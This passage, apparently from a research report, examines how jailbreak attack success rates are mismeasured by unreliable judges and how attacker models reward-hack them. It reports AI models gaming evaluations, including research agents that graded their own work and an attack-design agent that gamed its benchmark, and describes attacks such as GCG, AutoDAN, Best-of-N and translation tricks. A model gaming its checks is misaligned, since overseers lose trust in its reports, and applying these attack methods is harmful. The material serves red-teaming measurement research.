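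The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well JailJudge separated harmful from harmless replies. It is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen harmful reply a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect judge gets 1, and random scores get 0.5. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold above which a reply counts as harmful, so if it is low, changing the threshold won't help much.

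On replies from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUROC was 0.64 for GCG and 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE. Both attacks use the same kind of search, but only GCG-REINFORCE has a judge in the loop, so this comparison is the closest the audit comes to isolating the judge's effect. The lower AUROC for GCG-REINFORCE is consistent with reward hacking, since a search that exploits a judge's errors should produce replies that are hard to judge.

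The comparison is still weak evidence because it involves one judge and one target, and the researchers promise only 105 labeled replies for each combination of attack and model. If each figure came from 105 replies, divided evenly between harmful and harmless, the margin of error would be about ±0.11.

JailJudge may also not have been used in the search. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) used HarmBench's classifier to supply the attack's reward. If the audit did the same, the attack exploited HarmBench's classifier, and JailJudge then misclassified the resulting replies. That could happen if the two judges make similar mistakes, but it is less direct evidence of reward hacking than showing that an attack makes the judge supplying its reward less accurate.

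Schwinn and colleagues also tracked several attacks as their searches progressed. Human ratings of harmfulness did not clearly rise, which they take as a sign that the searches may be optimizing for noise in the judge. However, the ratings cover only flagged replies. If an attack raised the share of flagged replies from 1% to 50%, and 22% of flagged replies were harmful throughout, the ratings would stay flat even though the attack was producing 50 times as many harmful replies. The researchers suggest that attacks mostly work by stopping refusals, which fits this explanation.

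### Best-of-N falls from first to last

Among the kinds of results that papers publish, the clearest effect is on the ranking of Best-of-N. On Gemma-3-1B, the smallest target, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks compared, but it came last after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision.

The correction probably lowers the rate too much, though, because precision is measured per reply, while the attack success rate counts requests, which may each have several flagged replies. If 90% of requests have at least one flagged reply and precision is 30%, multiplying gives a corrected rate of 27%. But if each of those requests has five flagged replies, and each reply independently has a 30% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, which gives a corrected rate of 75%. Mistakes on the same request tend to be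 similar, so the true rate is probably between 27% and 75%.

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) uses the more generous formula. The attack it describes optimizes against a judge known to produce many false positives. After people labeled a sample of the flagged replies, the estimated success rate fell, especially against a target with a strong defense. But the optimized attack still did clearly better than the simpler method it was built on. A search guided by an unreliable judge can therefore produce more harmful replies as well as more false positives.

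Best-of-N has also done well under human review. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) manually checked every reply their judge flagged. They reported success rates of 89% against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with up to 10,000 tries per request. They counted any relevant information as a success, even if incomplete, so their standard was lenient too. Best-of-N's fall in the audit therefore applies to one small target and one way of scoring, and doesn't show that the method finds only false successes.

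### Why more tries produce more false successes

The earlier calculation for a cell in Rainbow Teaming's archive applies to any attack with many tries. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless reply with probability *f*, and its mistakes are independent, it passes over all of *K* harmless replies with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*K*</sup>. The chance of at least one false success is therefore

$$1 - (1 - f)^K$$

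With *f* = 1% and *K* = 100, this is about 63%. An attack that broke no requests would appear to have broken that share of them, even with a judge that correctly labels 99% of harmless replies.

When some replies really are harmful, precision also matters, and as the hate-speech classifier's case showed, it falls when real successes are rare. Let *q* be the chance that a given reply is really harmful, and *t* the chance that the judge flags a harmful reply. The precision is then

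$$\frac{qt}{qt + (1-q)f}$$

The figures in the table are for *t* = 90%, *f* = 1%, and a search that stops at the first flagged reply or after 100 tries.

| Chance that a reply is harmful | Requests counted as broken | Share of those that are real | Requests really broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99% | 91% | 91% |
| 1% | 85% | 48% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 67% | 8% | 5% |

The judge performs equally well in all three rows, but its precision falls from 91% to 8%. The measured rates also greatly understate the difference between the targets. The most resistant target appears to fail on two-thirds as many requests as the least resistant, but the search actually broke it on only about one-sixteenth as many.

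Stopping at the first flagged reply makes this worse. In the bottom row, a search that continued to 10,000 tries would almost certainly find a harmful reply, but a false positive usually ends it long before then. For some targets, Hughes and colleagues saw their success rate level off at large numbers of tries because searches had ended early on replies that people rejected. They had added filters to prevent this, such as ignoring replies of fewer than 50 words, but some false positives got through.

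These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that the judge's mistakes are independent. Suppose the judge makes no mistakes on 90% of requests and wrongly flags 10% of harmless replies to the rest. Its average false-positive rate is still 1%, but after 100 tries only about 10% of requests have a false success, compared with 63% under independence. An attack that learns from the judge can instead make false successes more common, because it learns to produce the kinds of reply that the judge misclassifies. If it raises *f* from 1% to 3%, the chance of a false success in 100 tries becomes 95%.

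### Eight attacks scored in three ways

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. It scored the replies with a list of refusal phrases, with a trained classifier, and with Qwen3-30B, a language model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions.

The ranking of attacks depended heavily on the scoring method. Translating requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, ranked first by keyword matching, with 144 successes out of 150 (96.0%), but last by the StrongREJECT-style judge, with 4 (2.7%). The researchers read the 50 replies that the classifier's selection step had picked for one target model, Vicuna. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as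 a success.

Part of the gap may come from how each method handled multiple replies to the same request. Keyword matching counted an attack as successful if any reply lacked a refusal phrase, while the classifier judged only one reply, which a separate model had selected. AutoDAN, a genetic attack that combines and mutates prompts, gives a cleaner comparison because it produced one final reply per request.

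| AutoDAN's target | Keyword matching | Classifier | StrongREJECT-style judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna | 100% | 4% | 64% |
| Qwen3 | 86% | 16% | 46% |

On Vicuna, the same attack succeeded on all 50 requests, on 2, or on 32, depending on the scoring method. The classifier gave the lowest count, but it scored the translation attack at 62.7%, far higher than the StrongREJECT-style judge did. It scored an attack that uses nested fictional scenes at 0%, while the judge scored it at 37.3%. The three methods evidently measure different things, and no single adjustment for strictness would make their results agree.

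Nguyen and colleagues had no systematic human labels, so their study shows how much the methods disagree but not which is right. They had not validated Qwen3-30B as a judge, and two of the attacks also used it to write or select prompts. Qwen3-30B gave the highest average score to one of those two attacks, which rewrites requests in a persuasive style.

The researchers also sent each unchanged request 100 times to Llama 2. On a single try, none of the three scoring methods had counted any request as a success. With 100 tries, keyword matching counted all 50 requests as successes, the classifier counted 80%, and the StrongREJECT-style judge counted 50%. Some of the replies counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. One researcher read the replies informally and estimated the real figure at about 42%. If that estimate is roughly right, repetition alone got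 harmful answers to a substantial share of the requests, and keyword matching reported more than twice the real success rate.

### When two success rates can be compared

Even a perfect judge would not make all published attack success rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues also require that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and that each estimate be accurate enough ("measurement validity").

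The main example of incoherence is a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for GCG. The study drew 392 replies to each request for its own attack and counted a success if the best one passed, but drew only one reply for GCG. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the new attack could have scored higher without being any better on a single try.

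Chouldechova and colleagues suggest comparing an attack's success rate with a baseline in which the original request is sent as many times as the attack is allowed to try. When they sent each request 50 times to Llama 2 7B, using a setting that makes replies very random, the success rate was 83%. The best of 17 published attacks had scored 88% on the same requests and model. The five-point gap means little because the two studies used different judges, but many of the other attacks had scored below 60%. Without this baseline, readers can't tell how much of an attack's success comes from the attack and how much from trying repeatedly.

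An attack success rate can also be invalid because some of the benchmark's requests aren't clearly harmful. In one collection of 160 supposedly harmful requests, the researchers examined the ten about political activities. They found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. An earlier study had used this category to argue that attacks easily defeated the policy.

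Judge errors can then distort a comparison even when everything else matches. If a target's true rate is α, the expected measured rate for single replies is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

with *t* and *f* as before. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both produce harmful replies half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Suppose the judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless replies from one model, but 90% and 30% from the other. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, though the models are equally safe. A judge's overall accuracy, even reported separately for each model, therefore isn't enough to show that a comparison is fair.

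Differences like this occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, which reversed the order.

### How well judges do on less selected replies

Judges look much better on test sets that aren't limited to replies another judge has flagged. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled replies, running the five that need a language model on the same one. The best was JADES, which divides a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the reply answers each. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other, and it wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. StrongREJECT came second on both sets.

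The second set is useful for comparison with the main audit because it excludes refusals and 73 of its 330 replies (22%) are real successes, the same share as among the audit's flagged replies. Mu's figures imply a precision of about 81% for StrongREJECT on this set, compared with 22% in the audit. The two studies used different versions of StrongREJECT, which may explain some of the gap, but they also selected their replies differently. Mu's came from a sample of non-refusals, whereas the audit's were replies that a judge had already flagged as harmful, from attacks that sometimes produced thousands of replies per request.

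A judge can also have high accuracy but poor precision. On the same set, a judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged were real successes. A judge that flagged no replies would have been right 78% of the time.

JADES would also be unreliable in a long search. If each harmless reply independently had a 3.9% chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance of at least one false success would be 33% in ten tries and 98% in 100. The real figures would probably be lower, since most replies in a search are plain refusals, which are easier to judge than the replies in this set.

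Automatic labels sometimes give nearly the right attack success rate. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) compared automatic and human labels for up to 300 replies from GPT-4.1 mini. The two success rates differed by at most 2.7 percentage points, and the automatic labels' precision was above 93%. The researchers chose a case with a high success rate, where precision should be high because most replies are harmful. Judge error matters most for well-defended targets, where developers most need to know the success rate.

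### Correcting for precision and missed harm

Schwinn and colleagues recommend correcting success rates for the judge's precision, as does Yang Gao (2026). Gao's *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* tested four judges on 596 labeled replies. Of the replies that HarmBench's classifier flagged as harmful, 84% were harmful (its precision), and it caught 97% of the harmful replies (its recall). For a judge like this, multiplying the measured success rate by the precision removes most of the error.

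The other three judges were small general-purpose language models with a short set of instructions. Their precision was between 81% and 94%, but their recall was between 6% and 65%. If the judge with 94% precision and 17% recall were given 1,000 replies, half of them harmful, it would flag about 93, of which 87 would be harmful. The measured success rate would be 9.3%, and correcting for precision would lower it to 8.7%, even further from the true rate of 50%.

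A full correction needs both quantities. The number of harmful replies that the judge catches equals the number it flags times its precision, and also the true number of harmful replies times its recall. So

$$\text{true rate} = \text{measured rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

for single replies. Estimating recall requires human labels for replies that the judge did not flag, which the main audit lacks. Precision also has to come from the same attack and target, because it depends on how common real successes are. Applying HarmBench's 84% to a new attack on a resistant target would be a serious mistake.

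### Asking for several flagged replies

Schwinn and colleagues also suggest collecting several flagged replies for each request before counting the request as broken. If the precision is *p* and mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* flagged replies is really harmful is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Raising that chance to 95% takes 2 replies at a precision of 84%, but 13 at the audit's 22%.

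It is also doubtful that the judge's errors are independent. Some requests may never yield a harmful reply but repeatedly yield the same harmless one, which the judge wrongly flags. Thirteen flagged copies of that reply are no better evidence than one, but the formula would still give 95% confidence. These cases don't show up in precision averaged over all requests. Collecting more flagged replies helps mainly because it gives people more to check and because the search no longer ends at its first false positive.

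### Equal budgets and other judges

Equal budgets address a different problem, which is that attacks with more tries have an unfair advantage. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna under unequal and equal budgets. When the request-rewriting attack could run five searches of up to five rounds each and the nested-fiction attack got one reply, the rewriting attack led by 64% to 32%. When each could produce at most five replies, the fiction attack led by 66% to 16%. The equal budget also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of replies may not fully explain the reversal.

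The number of replies is also an incomplete measure of effort. *AdversariaLLM* (Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2025) describes the software behind the main audit, which records model calls, time and computing operations. It separates the effort of finding a prompt from that of drawing replies to it. GCG spends most of its effort on the prompt and Best-of-N on the replies, so limiting only one kind of effort would favor one of the attacks. Software errors can also affect success rates. Fixing bugs in how attack programs divide text into tokens raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with no change in the attack or target.

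Two attacks with the same budget, say 100 tries each, can still get different numbers of false positives from the judge, for instance because one of them makes the target model produce strange text.

Rescoring the results with a judge that took no part in the search removes the errors specific to the judge that did. It can't remove errors that both make, and the main audit suggests there are many. Schwinn and colleagues measured agreement among their four judges with the score

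$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where *p* is now the share of judges that call a reply harmful. The score is 1 when all four agree, about 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. For several requests the judges agreed almost perfectly and were consistently wrong by the human labels. Averaging their scores did not help much either.

The researchers also checked how each judge did on replies that the other three had all misjudged. If the judges' mistakes were independent, each judge's accuracy should have been about the same as usual. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. Mistaken human labels could explain some of this drop, because a wrong label makes every judge that read the reply correctly look wrong. But people agreed on whether a reply was harmful in 95% of the cases the researchers rechecked, so labeling errors are unlikely to explain most of it.

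Another proposal is to keep only the requests that judges handle well. Keeping the 41 of 100 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%. This makes the benchmark more reliable but narrower, so it could miss an attack that mainly elicits subtle harms, such as propaganda. The researchers chose the 41 requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new replies may be lower than 70%.

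### What a human sample should contain

People can check a random sample of flagged replies instead of reading them all. If 22 of 100 turn out to be harmful, the precision is probably between about 14% and 30%, which is enough to reveal a badly inflated success rate. Each combination of attack and target being compared needs its own sample, because a pooled figure would hide the differences in precision that bias the comparison.

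Missed harm takes more human labels to measure. If people read 300 randomly chosen unflagged replies and find nothing harmful, the true rate of harm among unflagged replies could still be as high as about 1%. In a search with 10,000 replies to a request, the judge could therefore have missed about 100 harmful ones. Researchers can get by with fewer labels if they sample more heavily from replies that came close to being flagged and adjust the estimate for this.

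Labelers also need a definition of success, and these studies used different ones. Schwinn and colleagues counted willingness to comply, even if the instructions would not work. Hughes and colleagues counted any relevant information. Souly and colleagues had people rate how fully an attack had succeeded and built their judge to measure usefulness. A willing but useless answer to a request for malware would count as harmful in the main audit but score close to zero under StrongREJECT's formula. Some of the disagreement between judges and people may therefore come from different definitions of success, and correcting a success rate with labels made under another definition would introduce a new error.

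## How this compares with reward hacking in helpful models

Much of what went wrong with the attackers has also gone wrong in models trained to be cheerful, useful or correct. In the clearest parallel, retold by Dharna and colleagues, Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. The model learned to steer every story toward a wedding party. Usually the plot led there plausibly, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. The 2022 blog post that first described the case tested only openings from fiction, all of which led to weddings.

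Christiano attributes this to the reward model, which was a weak predictor of sentiment and was probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events. Even a small difference in confidence can strongly favor weddings. If the reward model gives wedding stories 0.95 and birthday stories 0.85, and the weight on the KL penalty is 0.02, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a wedding over a birthday by *e*⁵, or about 150.

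This is narrow success, because wedding stories really are cheerful. It closely resembles the DeepMind attacker's questions about being invisible. The opposite case is the GPT-2 model whose reward had its sign reversed, which wrote only sexually explicit text. OpenAI didn't plan these two runs as a pair, but one rewarded pleasant text and the other unpleasant text, and both ended with a single theme.

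### Nonsense that outscores GPT-5

False success also has a benign counterpart. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find text that a chatbot's reward model overrates. A fixed rule scrambled all of the language model's output into gibberish before the reward model scored it, and training made the high-scoring gibberish more likely. The reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models.

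On 100 test prompts, reference answers from GPT-5 scored 17.5 on average. The gibberish averaged 33.6 with one scrambling rule and 43.8 with another, and it outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt 97.6% and 100% of the time, respectively. Random strings averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5's answers. The reward model therefore gives ordinary nonsense low scores, and finding the nonsense it overrates took a search. In Rainbow Teaming, the classifier similarly failed on the unusual prompts that the search produced.

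However, Zhang and colleagues set out to fool the reward model. They scrambled the text and used no KL penalty, whereas a developer training a chatbot would normally penalize text so far from ordinary language. Their result shows how large a top-ranked reward model's errors can be, but it is not evidence that a model would find these particular errors in normal training.

### Which mistake training finds first

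Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's mistakes a model will exploit. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a language model as the judge. Some judges of this kind accept empty answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each such pattern, the researchers calculated its exposure before training:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

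*N* is the number of answers per training step (256), *p* is how often the untrained model produces the pattern, and *f* is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Exposure is how many times per step the model would be rewarded for the pattern at the start of training.

The model exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest starting frequency in only 2. In a further test with two competing patterns, the judge accepted one 61% of the time and the other 90%. The model exploited the one with the 61% acceptance rate because it already produced that pattern several times as often as the other.

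The same rule seems to apply to attackers. In both the DeepMind study and its replication, the theme that came to dominate was already present before reinforcement learning began.

In both settings, a judge's accuracy poorly predicts how well it resists exploitation. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges on hard problems. The judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one. Casper and colleagues' attackers likewise more easily fooled the judges that did better on ordinary statements.

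The whole study is limited by the fact that the researchers had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning, because the untrained model showed them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. In three control runs without planting, the model exploited nothing in 300 steps.

### A target that can be confused

The judge scores an attacker on another model's reply, so an attacker's reward hacking can take more forms than a chatbot's. In Rainbow Teaming, odd prompts confused both the target and the classifier. Lee and colleagues' target repeated hateful words while refusing, and some of Panfilov and colleagues' targets gave made-up help.

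OpenAI's GPT-Red has a filter for another trick of this kind. Its reward for jailbreaks measures how close the target's reply comes to a maximally harmful answer. An attacker could therefore score highly by writing the harmful content itself and asking the target only to translate it, even though the target would supply nothing new. Wallace and colleagues reject such attacks, along with any that don't resemble a plausible conversation. They don't report how often the attacker tried either kind of attack before the filters were added.

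The cases therefore support a difference in the form reward hacking takes, but the difference comes from the presence of a second model, not from the harmful goal. Fang and colleagues' toxic model had a harmful goal but no target model, and it failed much as chatbots do, by repeating the same themes and ignoring the prompt. A model rewarded for writing instructions that help another model solve problems would have a harmless goal, but it could hack its reward in the same ways as a model trained to attack another.

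A second model can also help keep attacks varied. In early experiments with a single target, Wallace and colleagues often saw the attacker settle on a narrow class of strategies. When they trained an attacker against nine different targets, it learned to look for each one's weakness, and attacks that worked on one target often failed on another. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes one model that plays both attacker and target. Its attacks converged on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, when only the attacker's role was trained, but stayed varied when both roles were trained. In Tava's results, however, training the target only delayed the narrowing.

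### When real successes are rare

Safety-trained targets refuse most harmful requests, so an attacker has few real successes early in training. Lyu and colleagues found that a similar scarcity of successes affects reward hacking in mathematics. Their model exploited the judge only on hard problems, which it had originally solved once or twice in eight tries, and never on problems it had solved five to seven times.

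The scoring method explains much of this. Training weighted answers much as in Tava's runs, but in groups of eight, so each accepted answer got a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

where *q* is the share of the eight that the judge accepted. If the judge accepts six, each gets a weight of about 0.5. If it accepts only one, that answer gets about 2.5, whether it is right or wrong. A false positive among seven failures thus has more than four times the influence of one among five correct answers.

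Attackers often start in a harder position than helpful models. About 4% of prompts from Tava's untrained attacker worked. If those successes were spread evenly, about half of the attacker's groups of 16 would contain none. A single false positive in such a group would get a weight of about 3.75.

The misleading outputs are also much more common for attackers. Empty answers made up about one in 9,000 of the mathematics model's outputs, but a refusal may be the target's usual reply. If a target refuses 96% of 256 prompts and the judge wrongly flags 1% of those refusals, the attacker receives about 2.5 false rewards per step. The lowest exposure that led to exploitation in the main mathematics runs was 1.9. That threshold comes from one small model and can't be applied directly here, but it suggests that an attacker could start hacking without any planted patterns.

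Lee and colleagues' hate-speech classifier fits this account, since it failed against a target that nearly always refused. A small result from OpenAI also fits. Wallace and colleagues reran human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, a model trained to resist GPT-Red, and recorded one success, but a person who inspected it found that the grader was wrong.

This difference has the most support of the four. It is only a difference of degree, though, because a hard mathematics problem creates the same conditions. The difference should grow as targets improve, unless their judges improve too.

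### Safety training that resists the reward

A model trained toward harm may still have habits from earlier training that work against its new goal. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the attacker must first learn to overcome its own refusals. The attacker rarely succeeds at that stage, so the training adds other rewards that it can earn without succeeding.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a written set of rules, including one against helping people cause serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering a certain class of harmful requests. After 60 steps of this second training, it gave harmful answers to 60% of test requests, compared with 82% for a version that had not been trained on the rules. After 120 steps, the two rates were about equal.

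The delay may have little to do with harm. A model trained on the same rules, except the one against harm, learned about as slowly, so any extensive earlier training might have had this effect. The earlier training did change the model's reasoning. The model trained on all the rules argued before 92% of its harmful answers that its rules didn't cover the request, compared with 34% for the model trained without the rule against harm.

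Wang and colleagues' one collapsed run is another hint, because it started from a safety-trained model and the matching run without safety training succeeded. But a single failure in one subject could easily be chance.

This evidence suggests only that earlier training can slow the learning of harmful behavior. Nobody appears to have tested whether earlier training also causes more reward hacking. It plausibly could, since real successes would arrive later and the judge's mistakes would have more time to shape the attacker's behavior. Earlier training can also conflict with a benign reward. Khursheed and colleagues had taught their models never to game an evaluation, but the models still learned to cheat when trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating.

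### Nobody to complain

A decline in performance might go undetected for longer in an attacker model than in a chatbot, because a chatbot has users who may notice it and an attacker has none. This is plausible, but no study found for this comparison tests it, and some evidence suggests that people are less reliable at noticing than this reasoning requires.

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarize articles and online posts, using people's preferences as the reward. The model learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 98% of the time in its summaries of news articles and 71% of the time in its summaries of posts. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of articles and 96% of posts. The researchers suspect that raters worked quickly by checking mainly whether a summary matched the source, and they admit that they failed to detect the problem. Copying did keep most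 of the summaries accurate.

A model's work can also become harder for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its answers improved, but its written solutions became so strange that people given 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately than before.

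People do read what attacker models write. Rainbow Teaming found that its archive was full of useless attacks, and Padmakumar and colleagues found hacks by reading samples. Whether anyone reads the output closely may matter more, and that depends on the research team as much as on the goal.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could isolate the effect of a harmful goal by training the same model with matched harmful and helpful rewards and counting the instances of reward hacking under each. A search found no such experiment, but two studies come close.

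Wang and colleagues rewarded the same models for wrong answers in some runs and for accurate answers in others. The runs that rewarded accuracy quickly reached the maximum reward, while most of the runs that rewarded wrong answers got there more slowly and produced less coherent models. Accuracy was probably easier to learn because the models had already been trained for it, so the difference may not be due to the harmful goal itself. The study also didn't measure how often a model fooled its grader.

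Kirchner and colleagues gave one model two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for solutions that were correct and that convinced a smaller model acting as the judge. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for solutions that were wrong but convincing. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could check the solutions in both roles. Fooling the judge is the purpose of the sneaky role, so it can't count as reward hacking there.

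A third version of their reward rewarded the model only for convincing the judge, not for giving wrong answers. In early rounds, the model's accuracy still fell below 20%, and the researchers stopped the run. A model with no harmful goal had ended up doing roughly what the sneaky reward encourages. After several rounds of retraining on such failures, some of the judges resisted this behavior for a full 8,000 training steps.

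A cleaner comparison would use two attackers on the same target chatbot. One would try to get insults from it, and the other something harmless that it produces just as rarely, such as a reply in rhyme. Judges with similar error rates would score both attackers, and people would check samples. If the two attackers hacked the reward equally often, the harmful goal would not be the cause.

### How often it happens

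Existing figures don't show whether training toward harmful or helpful behavior leads to more hacking. Most studies of attackers describe examples without giving a rate. The human audit of StrongREJECT found that 78% of flagged replies were false positives, but those replies came from attack methods that mostly involve no training, so the figure doesn't measure how often training runs go wrong.

Rates of reward hacking under benign goals vary widely with the task. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave 17 language models 38 research tasks without suggesting that they cheat. The study involved no training, so the cheating was by finished models gaming an evaluation. The models cheated in 30.5% of attempts on open-ended tasks, such as designing an experiment and reporting on it. They cheated in 2.9% of attempts on tasks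 with a specific product, such as a fast piece of code. Every model cheated on at least three tasks. On one task, every model that attempted it built its own evaluation and graded itself.

Agents that work on attacks behave much the same way. *Claudini* (2026) describes an AI agent that was improving attack algorithms. Once it ran out of legitimate ideas, it gamed its evaluation, and the gains did not carry over to held-out tests.

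Huang and colleagues found the tenfold gap among benign tasks alone, so how loosely a task is graded may matter more than whether its goal is harmful. Most of the attackers in this report had loosely graded goals, such as making a reply "offensive" or "unsafe". Some attack goals are much easier to check. In part of GPT-Red's training, for example, the target had to keep a PIN secret, and a simple program could check whether it had. An attacker has little room to fool such a program, even if its goal is very harmful.

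### What each mistake costs

When a chatbot hacks its reward, its score makes it look better than it is. Its developers may then release it, and users get flattery, padding or wrong answers. Developers can detect the problem with other tests, because people can compare the chatbot's answers with good ones.

An attacker's false successes make the target look weaker than it is. Developers may then spend time on weaknesses that don't exist or choose the worse of two models, even though underestimating a target may seem safer than overestimating it. They may also train the target to refuse the prompts behind those successes. One such prompt in Yun and colleagues' study was an ordinary question about treating tetanus. A target that learned to refuse many questions like it would be less useful and no safer. *Learning to Attack and Defend* guards against the extreme case, a target that refuses everything,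 by also rewarding the target for helpful answers to harmless requests.

Once developers have blocked its few attacks, a narrow attacker, like the one that only asked for rude poems, causes the opposite error, which is usually more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues describe this as a general problem with small collections of attacks, because models quickly overfit to the patterns in them and stay vulnerable to an opponent who adapts. In Rainbow Teaming, after a model had safety training on some of the attack prompts, the other prompts almost never worked, but a new search still found many that did.

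A broader attacker reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on whole categories of task in which it had never seen attacks. The model's average resistance on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%, though grading errors account for some of the failures.
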